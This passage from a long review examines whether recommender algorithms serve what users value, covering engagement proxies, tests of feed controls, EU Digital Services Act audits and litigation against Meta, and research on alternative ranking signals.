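| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

If people often reply to a post because they object to it, an algorithm that treats replies as a sign of interest will show them more such posts, and they may reply to those too. X's 2023 weights counted replies much more heavily than likes, which would have strengthened this loop.

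The evidence for the loop is thin. It comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those reactions (about 65) were replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of a bad feed than a "no" to the question in the Twitter audit, because a person who cares most about kindness may still want to read about border security or watch football highlights.

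Still, the Twitter audit also found a mismatch on politics, using a different method more than a year and a half earlier. Users rated the political posts the algorithm chose lower than the newest political posts from accounts they followed. Both studies predate the rewritten system that X published in January 2026 and the weights of August 2026, which cut the weight of a reply from 27 times that of a like to ten times. If replies were the main cause of the mismatch, it should now be smaller.

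### Furniture and films

Ranking by predicted behaviour looks better in online shopping. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) used a large randomised experiment by an online retailer. Some customers saw products ranked according to their own behaviour, while the others all saw the same bestseller ranking. Customers with personalised rankings looked at more products and bought more. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) identify the retailer as the furniture shop Wayfair in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*.

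That alone could mean that the retailer had become better at selling people things they would regret. Donnelly and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on consumer surplus, the difference between the most a customer would have paid for something and what they did pay. Suppose the bestseller list leads someone to a £200 chair they would have paid up to £230 for, and the personalised list leads them to a £220 chair they would have paid up to £300 for. Their surplus rises from £30 to £80, even though they spend more.

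The researchers also used their model to infer the retailer's goals. They found that the algorithm gave some weight to profit, but personalised rankings still increased consumer surplus substantially. They suggest that retailers may have good reason to serve customers well because they want repeat business. Greminger (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of how people search through a list. Rankings designed to maximise revenue can also benefit consumers, and do so only slightly less than rankings designed for that purpose.

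The Wayfair experiment directly measured only the increases in searching and buying. The gain in surplus is an estimate from a model that infers how much people value products from what they look at and buy, so it can't detect purchases that people later regret. But paying £220 for a chair is much better evidence of wanting it than clicking on a free post, because the buyer could have spent the money elsewhere. Furniture is also expensive enough that most people think before they buy.

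The best evidence on video streaming comes from studies by Netflix staff and academics who worked with the company. Zielnicki and colleagues modeled the choices of two million American members and used the model to predict what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one.

| Replacement | Predicted change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The type of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
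| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The researchers checked the model against an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent, and its predictions of how members would switch between titles correlated well with what happened (0.86). They also found that showing a title to more people explains much less of the recommender's effect than showing it to the right people, which suggests that the system is finding real differences in taste. But they decline to say how much members benefit, because the same increase in viewing could have causes that are better or worse for them. The earlier experiments they review found that personalised recommendations increased consumption on YouTube, Spotify and Google News, among others, but this doesn't establish that people were glad of the extra videos, songs or articles.

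The Netflix experiment on 8.5 million members, which found that a better recommender shifts viewing away from the biggest hits, included some measures closer to satisfaction. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept an older version of the recommender while the other received every improvement. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, the improvements had these effects:

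| Measure per member | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Titles given a thumbs-up | +0.57% |

Members therefore found more titles that they liked. But the average title they played was no better, and the share of played titles that received a thumbs-up fell slightly. The paper suggests that the new recommendations persuaded members to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, which people tend to like less. A member who tries two more films and enjoys one may well be better off, as long as the other didn't waste much of their time.

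These effects are small partly because the experiment tested two months of improvements, not the whole recommender. The thumbs are not fully independent evidence, because Netflix trains its system on them. But they are deliberate judgements, and their rise alongside viewing is encouraging. On Twitter, by contrast, the algorithm increased the time people spent but lowered their ratings of the political posts it chose.

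### Political posts, friends and purchases

Differences between platforms are hard to interpret because the studies used different measures. Nobody asked Netflix members or Wayfair customers the question that the Twitter users answered, and nobody has estimated the consumer surplus from a political post. The clearest evidence that the gap depends on content is in the Twitter audit, where the same people answered the same question about everything they saw. The algorithm did worse than a chronological list on politics but not overall, a difference that a single satisfaction score for the whole feed would not have shown.

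The setting also seems to matter. Agan and colleagues explain this by suggesting that engagement is a better guide to what people value when they think before they act. They suggest that platforms could use surveys to find out how automatic each kind of behaviour is. Their explanation fits the difference between scrolling through a feed and buying furniture, and perhaps also between reacting to friends' posts and adding new friends.

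Replies are a problem for this explanation. Writing one takes more thought than liking a post, yet on X, replies matched people's values less well than likes did. A reader can spend five minutes replying to a post they wish they had never seen, so the effort shows that they cared about the post but not whether they wanted to see it.

A platform therefore needs to know why people usually perform an action, as well as how much thought they put into it. A furniture shop's sales are a more reliable sign of what people value than replies to political posts on a social network, since people usually buy furniture because they want it but may reply to a post because they object to it.

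## Do user controls work, and do legally required audits check them?

When YouTube puts a "Not interested" button beside a video, it implies that pressing the button will change what the viewer sees next. Testing this is much easier than testing whether a feed gives people what they value. Some people press the button, others don't, and the tester counts the unwanted videos each group receives afterwards.

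Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a large test of this kind, *Does This Button Work?*, in September 2022. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube and randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. In most groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback that the site already accepted, while in a control group it sent nothing. A machine-learning model then estimated how often later recommendations resembled a video the volunteer had rejected.

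| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in similar recommendations |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations in the control group resembled a rejected video, clicking "Not interested" would cut that to about 18, and clicking "Don't recommend channel" would cut it to about 11.

YouTube replied that its controls don't filter out entire topics, because this could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to the measure, since someone who rejects one video about a football match may still want others, and "Don't recommend channel" could remove a channel but leave many similar videos from other channels. But a viewer can't tell from the words "Not interested" whether they apply to the video, its topic or its maker, and 11% is a small effect in any of these cases.

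Liu, Wu and Resnick found a far larger effect in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then repeat a single action to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" on the home page worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations there. It made little difference to the recommendations beside a playing video.

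The two results are compatible. Mozilla's volunteers used their own accounts and pressed the button when they felt like it, while the test accounts had a short, one-sided history and pressed it repeatedly. If each press removed 11% of the remaining unwanted videos, 18 presses would remove 88%. This is only an illustration, since neither study measured the effect of each press, but it shows how a button could disappoint most users and still work for a persistent one. Many people never try the button, and in a survey of 300 American YouTube users by Liu and colleagues, 44% didn't know it existed.

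### Instructions in the user's own words

*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes several newer controls that accept more specific requests. Instagram lets people adjust topics across its main feed, Reels and Explore page, and TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests and give feedback on recommendations in their own words. A large language model interprets the text, and Meta says the recommendations can change within the same session.

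Requests in plain language let users ask for things that are hard to express with a button, such as Trattner's example, "Keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos". They also add another proxy, because the system acts on a language model's interpretation of the request, which may be wrong.

Meta also says that it combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, therefore asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does later. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. If the reader asks it to stop and then opens one related article, it is unclear whether the request or the click should count for more.

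A user's request could stop working if the recommender only subtracts a fixed amount from a video's score. Suppose a disaster video scores 0.30 and a local news report scores 0.20. A request for fewer disaster videos subtracts 0.15, which lowers the disaster video to 0.15 and puts the report on top. The user then watches several videos about a nearby flood, and the predicted score for disaster videos rises to 0.40. After the deduction they score 0.25, so they rank above the report again, although the user never withdrew the request.

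A strict filter would keep them out, but it might also hide videos about the flood that the user needs. Trattner argues that platforms should let people choose between requests, such as seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month or excluding it until further notice. A pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, while a request to "show less" could adapt to later behaviour as long as the platform explains this. At present, users often have to guess what a control will do. TikTok states that its topic controls don't eliminate subjects entirely, and after a reset on Instagram, personalisation starts again from the user's next interactions.

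Testing such promises takes longer than checking that a button works. A tester who paused a topic and checked the feed that evening might find the topic gone but miss its return a week later. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic comes back before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline is needed because some topics fade anyway, as disaster videos do once a disaster is over.

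### Steering models and ignoring requests

It is also uncertain how far a recommender can respond to guidance, even if its makers want it to. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, introduced a test of this called CtrlBench-Rec. They built small recommenders from five different models and public data on films and toys. Agents run by a language model tried to get each recommender to show as many items as possible from a target set, such as films of one genre. The agents couldn't see inside the recommenders and could steer them only by choosing what to click.

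Zhou and colleagues started with 100 agents, grouped those that behaved alike and merged the lessons from each group into one agent, leaving 26. The table compares the share of target films that these agents had found after 20 rounds with the share found by 26 agents that clicked at random.

| Recommender model | Random agents | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| NARM | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| SASRec | 6.6% | 9.0% |
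| TwHIN-BERT | 7.2% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.1% | 13.9% |
| BGE | 23.4% | 27.4% |

Trained agents that deliberately steered the recommender found 17% to 67% more films than agents that clicked at random. The choice of recommender mattered much more, and the trained agents found seven times as many films with BGE as with NARM. A user's influence may therefore depend more on how the platform built its recommender than on how cleverly the user behaves.

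When Zhou and colleagues extended the test to 200 rounds, their best method levelled off at about 55% of the target items. They conclude that the recommender had no reliable way to retrieve the rest. That may be right, but a method they didn't try might get further.

In Zhou and colleagues' CtrlBench-Rec tests, the agents found about three of the catalogue's 44 film noirs (6.8%) and 30 of its 471 romances (6.4%). Zhou and colleagues treat these as similar failures, but 30 romances would give a fan plenty to watch, so the problem is much more serious for fans of film noir, whose taste is rarer. CtrlBench-Rec tests only steering through behaviour on small simulated systems, so it doesn't show how well Facebook or YouTube follows a direct instruction.

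A recommender may learn from its training data to ignore direct instructions. *When the Label Ignores the Request* (Suresh, 2026) audits a dataset of conversations about music used in a 2026 competition. In each conversation, one language model plays a listener who asks for songs, and another plays the recommender. The song the second model picks becomes the "correct" answer, which competitors train their systems to predict.

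Many answers are reasonable for a request like "something moody for late-night driving", so Suresh looked at requests for a particular song, where anyone can check the answer. A simple program found 82 such requests among 8,000 turns of conversation, and in 41 of them the official answer was a different song. For example, one listener asked for "Mothership Connection (Star Child)" by Parliament, and the official answer was "Intimate Connection" by Kleeer.

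The cause seems to be a simulation rule that limited the recommender to a pool of 16 to 32 songs, with no repeats. If the requested song wasn't in the pool, the recommender had to play something else. These conflicts became more common as the pool shrank, rising from about a sixth of these requests in the first turn to more than two-thirds in turns five to eight.

Suresh then retrained a recommender with the requested songs added as correct answers, which affected only 1.5% of the training turns. A comparison model could also detect these requests but learned only from the official answers.

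| | Official answers only | Requested songs added |
|---|---|---|
| Requested song ranked first (of 82) | 46 | 66 |
| Requested song missing from the top 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Official score, all 8,000 turns | 0.1908 | 0.1914 |

The official score hardly changed, because requests for a particular song made up only 1% of the test. A team that watched only this score wouldn't have noticed whether its system was following such requests. The listeners were simulated and there were only 82 requests, so the 50% conflict rate is not evidence of how often conflicts occur on real music services. On those services too, however, an overall accuracy score can hide what happens when users give instructions.

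### What EU law requires

The DSA gives researchers access to data and also sets rules for recommenders and the settings that control them. Some of these rules apply to online platforms in general, and others only to the very large ones.

| Article | Applies to | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | Don't design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users |
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the recommender's main parameters and how users can influence them; if there are several ways to order the feed, make the choice directly and easily accessible |
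| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from recommenders |
| 37 | Very large platforms | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one option for each recommender that isn't based on profiling |

Profiling here means automated personalisation based on patterns in someone's data or behaviour. An option without profiling needn't be chronological. For example, it could show everyone the same list of the day's most popular posts. Trattner notes that neither Article 27 nor Article 38 gives users a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets, but the guidelines are voluntary.

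None of these articles requires a recommender to show people what they value. A platform could rank by watch time, explain this on a help page, offer a second feed without profiling, and comply with Articles 27 and 38 even if its users regretted most of what they watched.

In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt finds a more demanding standard in the purpose limitation principle of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A company must state a specific purpose for using personal data, and may use only what is necessary for that purpose. Consent is valid only for the stated purpose. She argues that platforms must therefore admit when they use people's behaviour to raise their own revenue. She thinks people might freely consent to the use of their data for relevant recommendations, but would probably refuse if the recommendations mainly served an advertiser or the platform.

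On this view, a platform that says it records clicks to find posts people want would legally have to show that it needs the clicks for that. The Twitter audit described earlier found that an algorithm with a long record of each user's behaviour beat a list of the newest posts by only 0.06 standard deviations. The audit took place in the United States, but a European regulator could reasonably ask whether such a small advantage makes so much data necessary.

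Platforms can avoid the argument by stating several purposes, including advertising, and wording them broadly. They can also rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of consent, although users can object and their rights may outweigh that interest. Hildebrandt accepts that companies can disobey the GDPR, because it has only the "force of law", and that much depends on enforcement.

### What the auditors checked

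The annual audits under Article 37 are supposed to establish whether platforms comply with the DSA. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Across the four reports, the auditors used three different methods to check whether platforms met their duty to let users choose and change their recommender options.

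| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Recommendations changed after the auditor changed the options, so the options influence the main parameters |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | The setting existed and was directly and easily accessible |
| TikTok | KPMG | Not enough evidence to determine whether the options properly altered the recommendations throughout the period |

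The check on Facebook and Instagram showed only that people could find and use a setting, not what happened to their feeds afterwards. EY's reports on the two platforms were nearly identical. The check on YouTube went further by examining the recommendations, but Solarova and colleagues point out that it gave no figure for how much they changed. A button could have "influence" whether it removed 11% of unwanted videos or 88%.

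KPMG was the most open about what it couldn't establish, and it gave TikTok a negative conclusion. YouTube and Meta received positive ones, although their systems were about as hard to check. Because platforms depend on their auditors' conclusions, this difference gives them a reason to prefer auditors who look less closely. Solarova and colleagues warn that auditors may also depend on the platforms for money.

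The auditors use methods from financial reporting. They inspect documents, interview managers, watch staff carry out a procedure and sometimes repeat it themselves. These methods work for an approval process, which stays the same until someone changes it. A recommender keeps learning from new data, so a setting that worked on the day of the audit may work less well later.

A platform's own explanations can also mislead an auditor who relies on them. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the reasons TikTok gave for its recommendations. For test accounts that had never posted a comment, 34% of the videos came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

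They recommend that auditors use automated accounts instead, as academic researchers do. For example, to check a feed option that is supposed to work without profiling, an auditor could have one account watch football for a week and another watch cookery, then switch both to that option. If their feeds still differed more than the feeds of two accounts with the same history, the platform would probably still be using the history. The auditor could repeat the test every month.

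Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential parts may describe more thorough tests, and later audits may be better. The researchers specialise partly in the method they recommend, and they acknowledge that professional auditors might see the reports differently. But a court case soon provided independent evidence about Meta's setting.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

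In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over the choice of feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Both apps offered a feed without profiling, but Bits of Freedom complained that this feed was hard to find and that each app returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened it or moved to another section.

On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had violated the DSA by failing to preserve people's choice of a chronological feed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). The court ordered Meta to keep that choice for Dutch users when they close the app or visit another section. It said that having to choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue".

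The court also found that the option wasn't directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page, in the Reels sections of either platform, or on the home page of Instagram's Android app. EY's audit had concluded the opposite about both platforms. The audit covered a period that ended more than a year before the lawsuit, so the interfaces may have changed. Still, an auditor who checks only that a setting exists could easily miss that it switches itself off, because you only see that after closing and reopening the app.

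According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), Meta argued that any measures should apply only until the Dutch election on 29 October 2025, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to make the changes. Meta also argued that the issue was a matter for the European Commission and European-level regulators, not national courts. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original ruling.

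The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March 2026 (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta still disagreed with the finding that it had broken the DSA, but it had withdrawn its objections and planned to argue the point in separate proceedings. The appeal therefore mainly concerned whether the case was urgent and how large the penalties should be, and the judges didn't reconsider whether Meta's design was lawful. They kept the penalty at €100,000 for each day of non-compliance but doubled the maximum to €10 million.

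Bits of Freedom lost on some points. It argued that a small arrow beside "For you" on Instagram didn't make it clear enough that there were other feeds, but the court thought most people would recognise the arrow as a menu. The court also declined to consider whether people who chose the feed without profiling lost useful functions, because Bits of Freedom hadn't made a formal claim about this. A platform could therefore obey the order and still make the alternative feed less attractive in other ways.

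Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reported that Meta would challenge the ruling. The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. According to Fabbri, a ruling for Meta could allow it to once again give Dutch users the same feeds as the rest of the EU.

In the meantime, the campaigners had to find out whether Meta was obeying. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") describes how they decided beforehand what the changes should look like, then tested the apps repeatedly for months. Meta introduced the changes in stages, and about 4% of users still had the old interface two months after most had the new one. Meta told the court that this was because of bugs and other technical problems.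 It also often shows different groups of users different versions of the same screen to see which works better. When testers saw something unexpected, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a failure to comply.

A few test accounts wouldn't have been enough to reliably detect the old interface. If 4% of users still have it, ten randomly chosen accounts have a 66% chance of all showing the new one. Testers would need 74 accounts for a 95% chance of finding at least one with the old interface. By August 2026, with help from users and technical experts, Bits of Freedom concluded that Meta now seemed to comply with all the orders.

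### Regulators' investigations

The Dutch order applies only in the Netherlands. Fabbri noted in July 2026 that the Commission had not yet published an official interpretation of what Article 27 requires of these settings. Ireland's regulator may settle part of that question, because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. Bits of Freedom and three other organisations filed a complaint in Ireland in April 2025 on behalf of an Irish user, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026).

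Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations into Meta on 5 May 2026. According to the regulator's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, they will examine whether people can easily choose and change their recommender on Facebook and Instagram, and whether the platforms' design deceives or manipulates people away from choosing a feed that isn't based on profiling. In July, The Irish Times reported that Meta had responded by seeking a court order to halt the investigations (*Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*, 2026).

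Control over feeds may also affect whether platforms are liable for what their users post. Services that host posts have a legal protection in the EU that keeps them from being automatically liable for every post. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a service can lose this protection if it uses an algorithm to control how content spreads (Hof, 2026, *The Algorithm, Singular*). A German court later applied the ruling and named Mastodon and Bluesky as examples of social networks that could keep the protection. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, thinks that the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but that its reasoning about user control could be useful. If other courts follow that reasoning, platforms will have a financial reason to give users control, and judges will need evidence that the controls work.

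The Commission has focused on the design of the feeds themselves. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok for "addictive design", including endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. It made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*.

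On 6 November the European Commission went further into how a recommender interprets behaviour. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objects to "rabbit holes", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image are shown more and more of them. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". This is an objection to a proxy, because someone may watch weight-loss videos to the end out of anxiety about their body, and TikTok's system would count that the same way as enjoyment.

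According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok breached Article 34 by not properly assessing how its recommender could create or worsen these risks, and Article 35 by not taking effective measures against them. TikTok disputes the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

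These duties apply whether or not a user changes any settings. That matters because a person absorbed in distressing videos may be among the least likely to look for the settings. Trattner says that controls in general can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

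## Can better proxies close the gap?

A platform's default ranking depends on its choice of target proxy, and several research teams have looked for better targets than engagement alone.

### Working backwards from "See less often"

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) use the engagement data platforms already have, but without the hand-set weights. They treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. The recommender's target is the probability that V = 1, given everything the user did with the item.

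Nobody can observe V, so the method needs an "anchor", an action whose meaning the designer assumes. For Twitter, Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people never press it on something they value. They rejected the like button because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

Few people press "See less often", but how often they do so after other actions is informative. Suppose people press it on 4% of the notifications that they click on but don't value. If they press it on 1% of all the notifications they click on, a quarter of those must have been unwanted, because 4% of 25% is 1%. With this anchor, the calculation is:

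P(V = 1 | actions) = 1 − P(press | actions) / P(press | V = 0, actions)

A click therefore implies a 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 chance that the user values the notification. Users have to click before they can reply. If they press the button on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, and replying doesn't change how readily they press it, a reply implies a 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95 chance that the user values the notification.

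The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. First, it carries information about value regardless of the user's other actions. Second, it doesn't influence those actions, which is plausible for a button that people usually press last. Third, once someone has pressed it, whether they clicked beforehand doesn't change the chance that they value the item. The designer also has to draw a diagram, called a Bayesian network, showing which actions depend on which others.

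Milli and colleagues applied this to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's algorithms sent to millions of users. They started from a 0.5 chance that a user values a notification. The table shows how some actions changed that estimate, both with the full diagram and with one without the link between clicking or opening a notification and pressing "See less often".

| Action | Chance of value, full diagram | Chance of value, link left out |
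|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Watching a video | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Clicking on a link | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Replying | 0.93 | 0.57 |

People press the button more often after a click because they need to see a tweet before they know they don't want it. When the diagram left out that link, the model treated most forms of engagement as signs of dislike. Once the link was included, likes and retweets implied about a 0.95 chance of value. The model also learned relationships that a weighted sum can't express. A long stay in the app implied a 0.91 chance of value if the notification had brought the person there, but only 0.64 if they were already in the app when they clicked.

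The 4% in my example is the hardest number to obtain because it concerns notifications that people didn't value. To work it out, Milli and colleagues needed to know how often people click on such notifications. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. The new measure therefore depends partly on how well the old algorithm chose notifications that users value. They warn that if the old algorithm was optimized for clicks, people may click on its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value.

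The figure for replies also looks too high. If people who reply in anger press the button on only 0.5% of unwanted notifications, instead of 4%, then a press rate of 0.2% means that 40% of the replies were to unwanted notifications, not 5%. The later study of X users' values found that the posts people replied to matched their values poorly.

Milli and colleagues checked whether the estimates made sense relative to one another, but not whether they predicted survey answers or whether users preferred notifications chosen this way. Milli later led the Twitter audit, which asked people directly and re-ranked posts by their answers. The feed formula X published in 2026 is still a weighted sum, so X doesn't seem to have adopted the anchor method for its feed.

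### Surveys and quality scores

A platform can also add new signals to the weighted sum. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop for 18 people from industry and academia, representing seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items, such as "Is this post worth your time?", and several used the responses to predict how everyone else would answer, as YouTube does. The sample of surveyed users is small, but it is random, which avoids a bias in engagement data, where a few very active users often account for most of the activity.

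One platform said that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. Such predictions are a poor guide to any single post, but they can still help a feed, which selects from thousands. If predictions and answers are roughly normally distributed, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions will have answers averaging 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. The same model could work well on posts about cats and badly on posts about politics, so several platforms thought they might need extra survey data for some subjects.

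Platforms also use quality scores, which are the same for every viewer. Paid raters, trained models or simple rules may label a post as clickbait, spam or copied material. Cunningham and colleagues describe two company experiments in which these scores had opposite effects in the short and long run.

| Experiment | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality scores from a random group's ranking | More activity after one month, including 0.4% more posts seen | Less activity after two years |
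| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |

A team that tested either change for two weeks would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Another quality signal is whether a post appeals to people who usually disagree. Ranking by this signal is called bridging. In 2020 Facebook staff found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those popular with only one side.

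Cunningham and colleagues conclude that surveys and quality scores can keep more people using the platform, but the evidence that they make people more satisfied is weaker. Participants said that ranking changes can affect how many users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom change overall satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. Much of the evidence also comes from companies' internal studies and the recollections of their staff, so outsiders can't check it.

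The group published a revised version in a scientific journal in 2025. Platforms have continued to use surveys to check their older signals, as Meta did with Reels.

### Return visits

A platform could look at whether people come back instead of asking them whether a visit was worthwhile. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier, Lazaric and Nickel, takes this approach, using temporal point processes (mathematical models of when events happen) to try to separate usefulness from engagement. Timing could help because a craving may bring someone back within minutes, while a useful visit may make them more likely to return next week.

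*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) has a simple model of this kind. If a recommendation's utility to the user is above a threshold, the user interacts more often, and if it is below, they interact less often and may eventually leave. In the model, the user's interest also falls with long use, so a platform may keep people longer by suggesting breaks.

In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both watched six videos per session, but Ana gained 14 from each session and Ben only 2. Suppose the threshold is 5, and each session makes a person visit 10% more often if they gained more than that and 10% less often if they gained less. After ten sessions, Ana will visit about 2.6 times as often as she did at first and Ben about a third as often, so return visits would distinguish them.

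But people also return out of habit, and if each session strengthens Ben's habit, he may visit as often as Ana. Judging feeds by return visits can also favour the engagement-based rankings that researchers are trying to improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that users with roughly chronological feeds come back less, and that this difference lasts for months or years. Yet in the Twitter audit, people liked the posts in the engagement-based feed only slightly more than the newest posts.

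Finding out which weights would bring people back is also difficult. An experiment has to be large and long, so a platform can test only a few combinations. Past data cover more combinations, but people who reply a lot may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect whether they return. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms haven't agreed on a method, although workshop participants thought actions requiring effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were usually the better signs.

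Researchers are still interested in the idea. Later papers that cite *System-2 Recommenders* include *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) and *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (2026). PEAR, the rule that sometimes shows niche items to find the users who like them, is another way to serve users better without measuring value directly.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of alternative rankings evaluated methods meant to benefit society as well as users. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a competition for ranking methods that might reduce hostility between political groups or keep people better informed. They tested three of the entries and two methods of their own on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. They randomly assigned participants to one of the five rankings or to a control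 group that kept the platforms' own rankings. A browser extension changed people's feeds between September 2024 and February 2025, a period including the presidential election.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Another measure combined four questions about recent experiences on each platform, such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. The table gives effects on both measures in standard deviations and effects on active time in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

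| Ranking | Polarisation | Good experiences | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move compassionate, curious or reasoned posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Do the same, and move insults and outrage down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
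| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add news from 95 reliable sources | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties fell by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, although this result alone is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare this drop with the gap's average rise of 0.6 points a year in recent decades. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. Their support for political violence, their empathy for the other party and their knowledge of the news didn't change significantly.

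Well-being didn't change either. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so any real effect was probably very small.

The reduction in polarisation is encouraging but not conclusive. All five estimates are in the same direction, and Stray and colleagues had registered their plan in advance. But they had ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result would probably not survive a strict correction for testing so many, though the fall in good experiences probably would. That fall appeared mainly with the added news and the posts that defy stereotypes. They suggest that news is often unpleasant, people may dislike having their preconceptions challenged, and the new posts may have displaced ones people valued.

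Better behaviour didn't always reduce the time people spent on the platforms. People in the study spent about three minutes a day on X, and the ranking that moved insults and outrage down increased this by about 16%. X's own ranking therefore wasn't maximising their time on the site. The paper's headline figures are harder to interpret. It reports that the five rankings together increased daily use by 0.32 minutes on X and reduced it by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. But it gives almost exactly the same figures for the first two rankings alone, and the five separate effects on X average only 0.13 minutes.

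These rankings rely on proxies too, since a language model or another classifier has to identify compassionate or stereotype-defying posts. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance after finding that it mostly measured comment length. They also didn't systematically check the model used to judge whether a post would interest both parties, and the ranking that relied on it had the smallest effect on polarisation.

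### A job one likes or a job one can get

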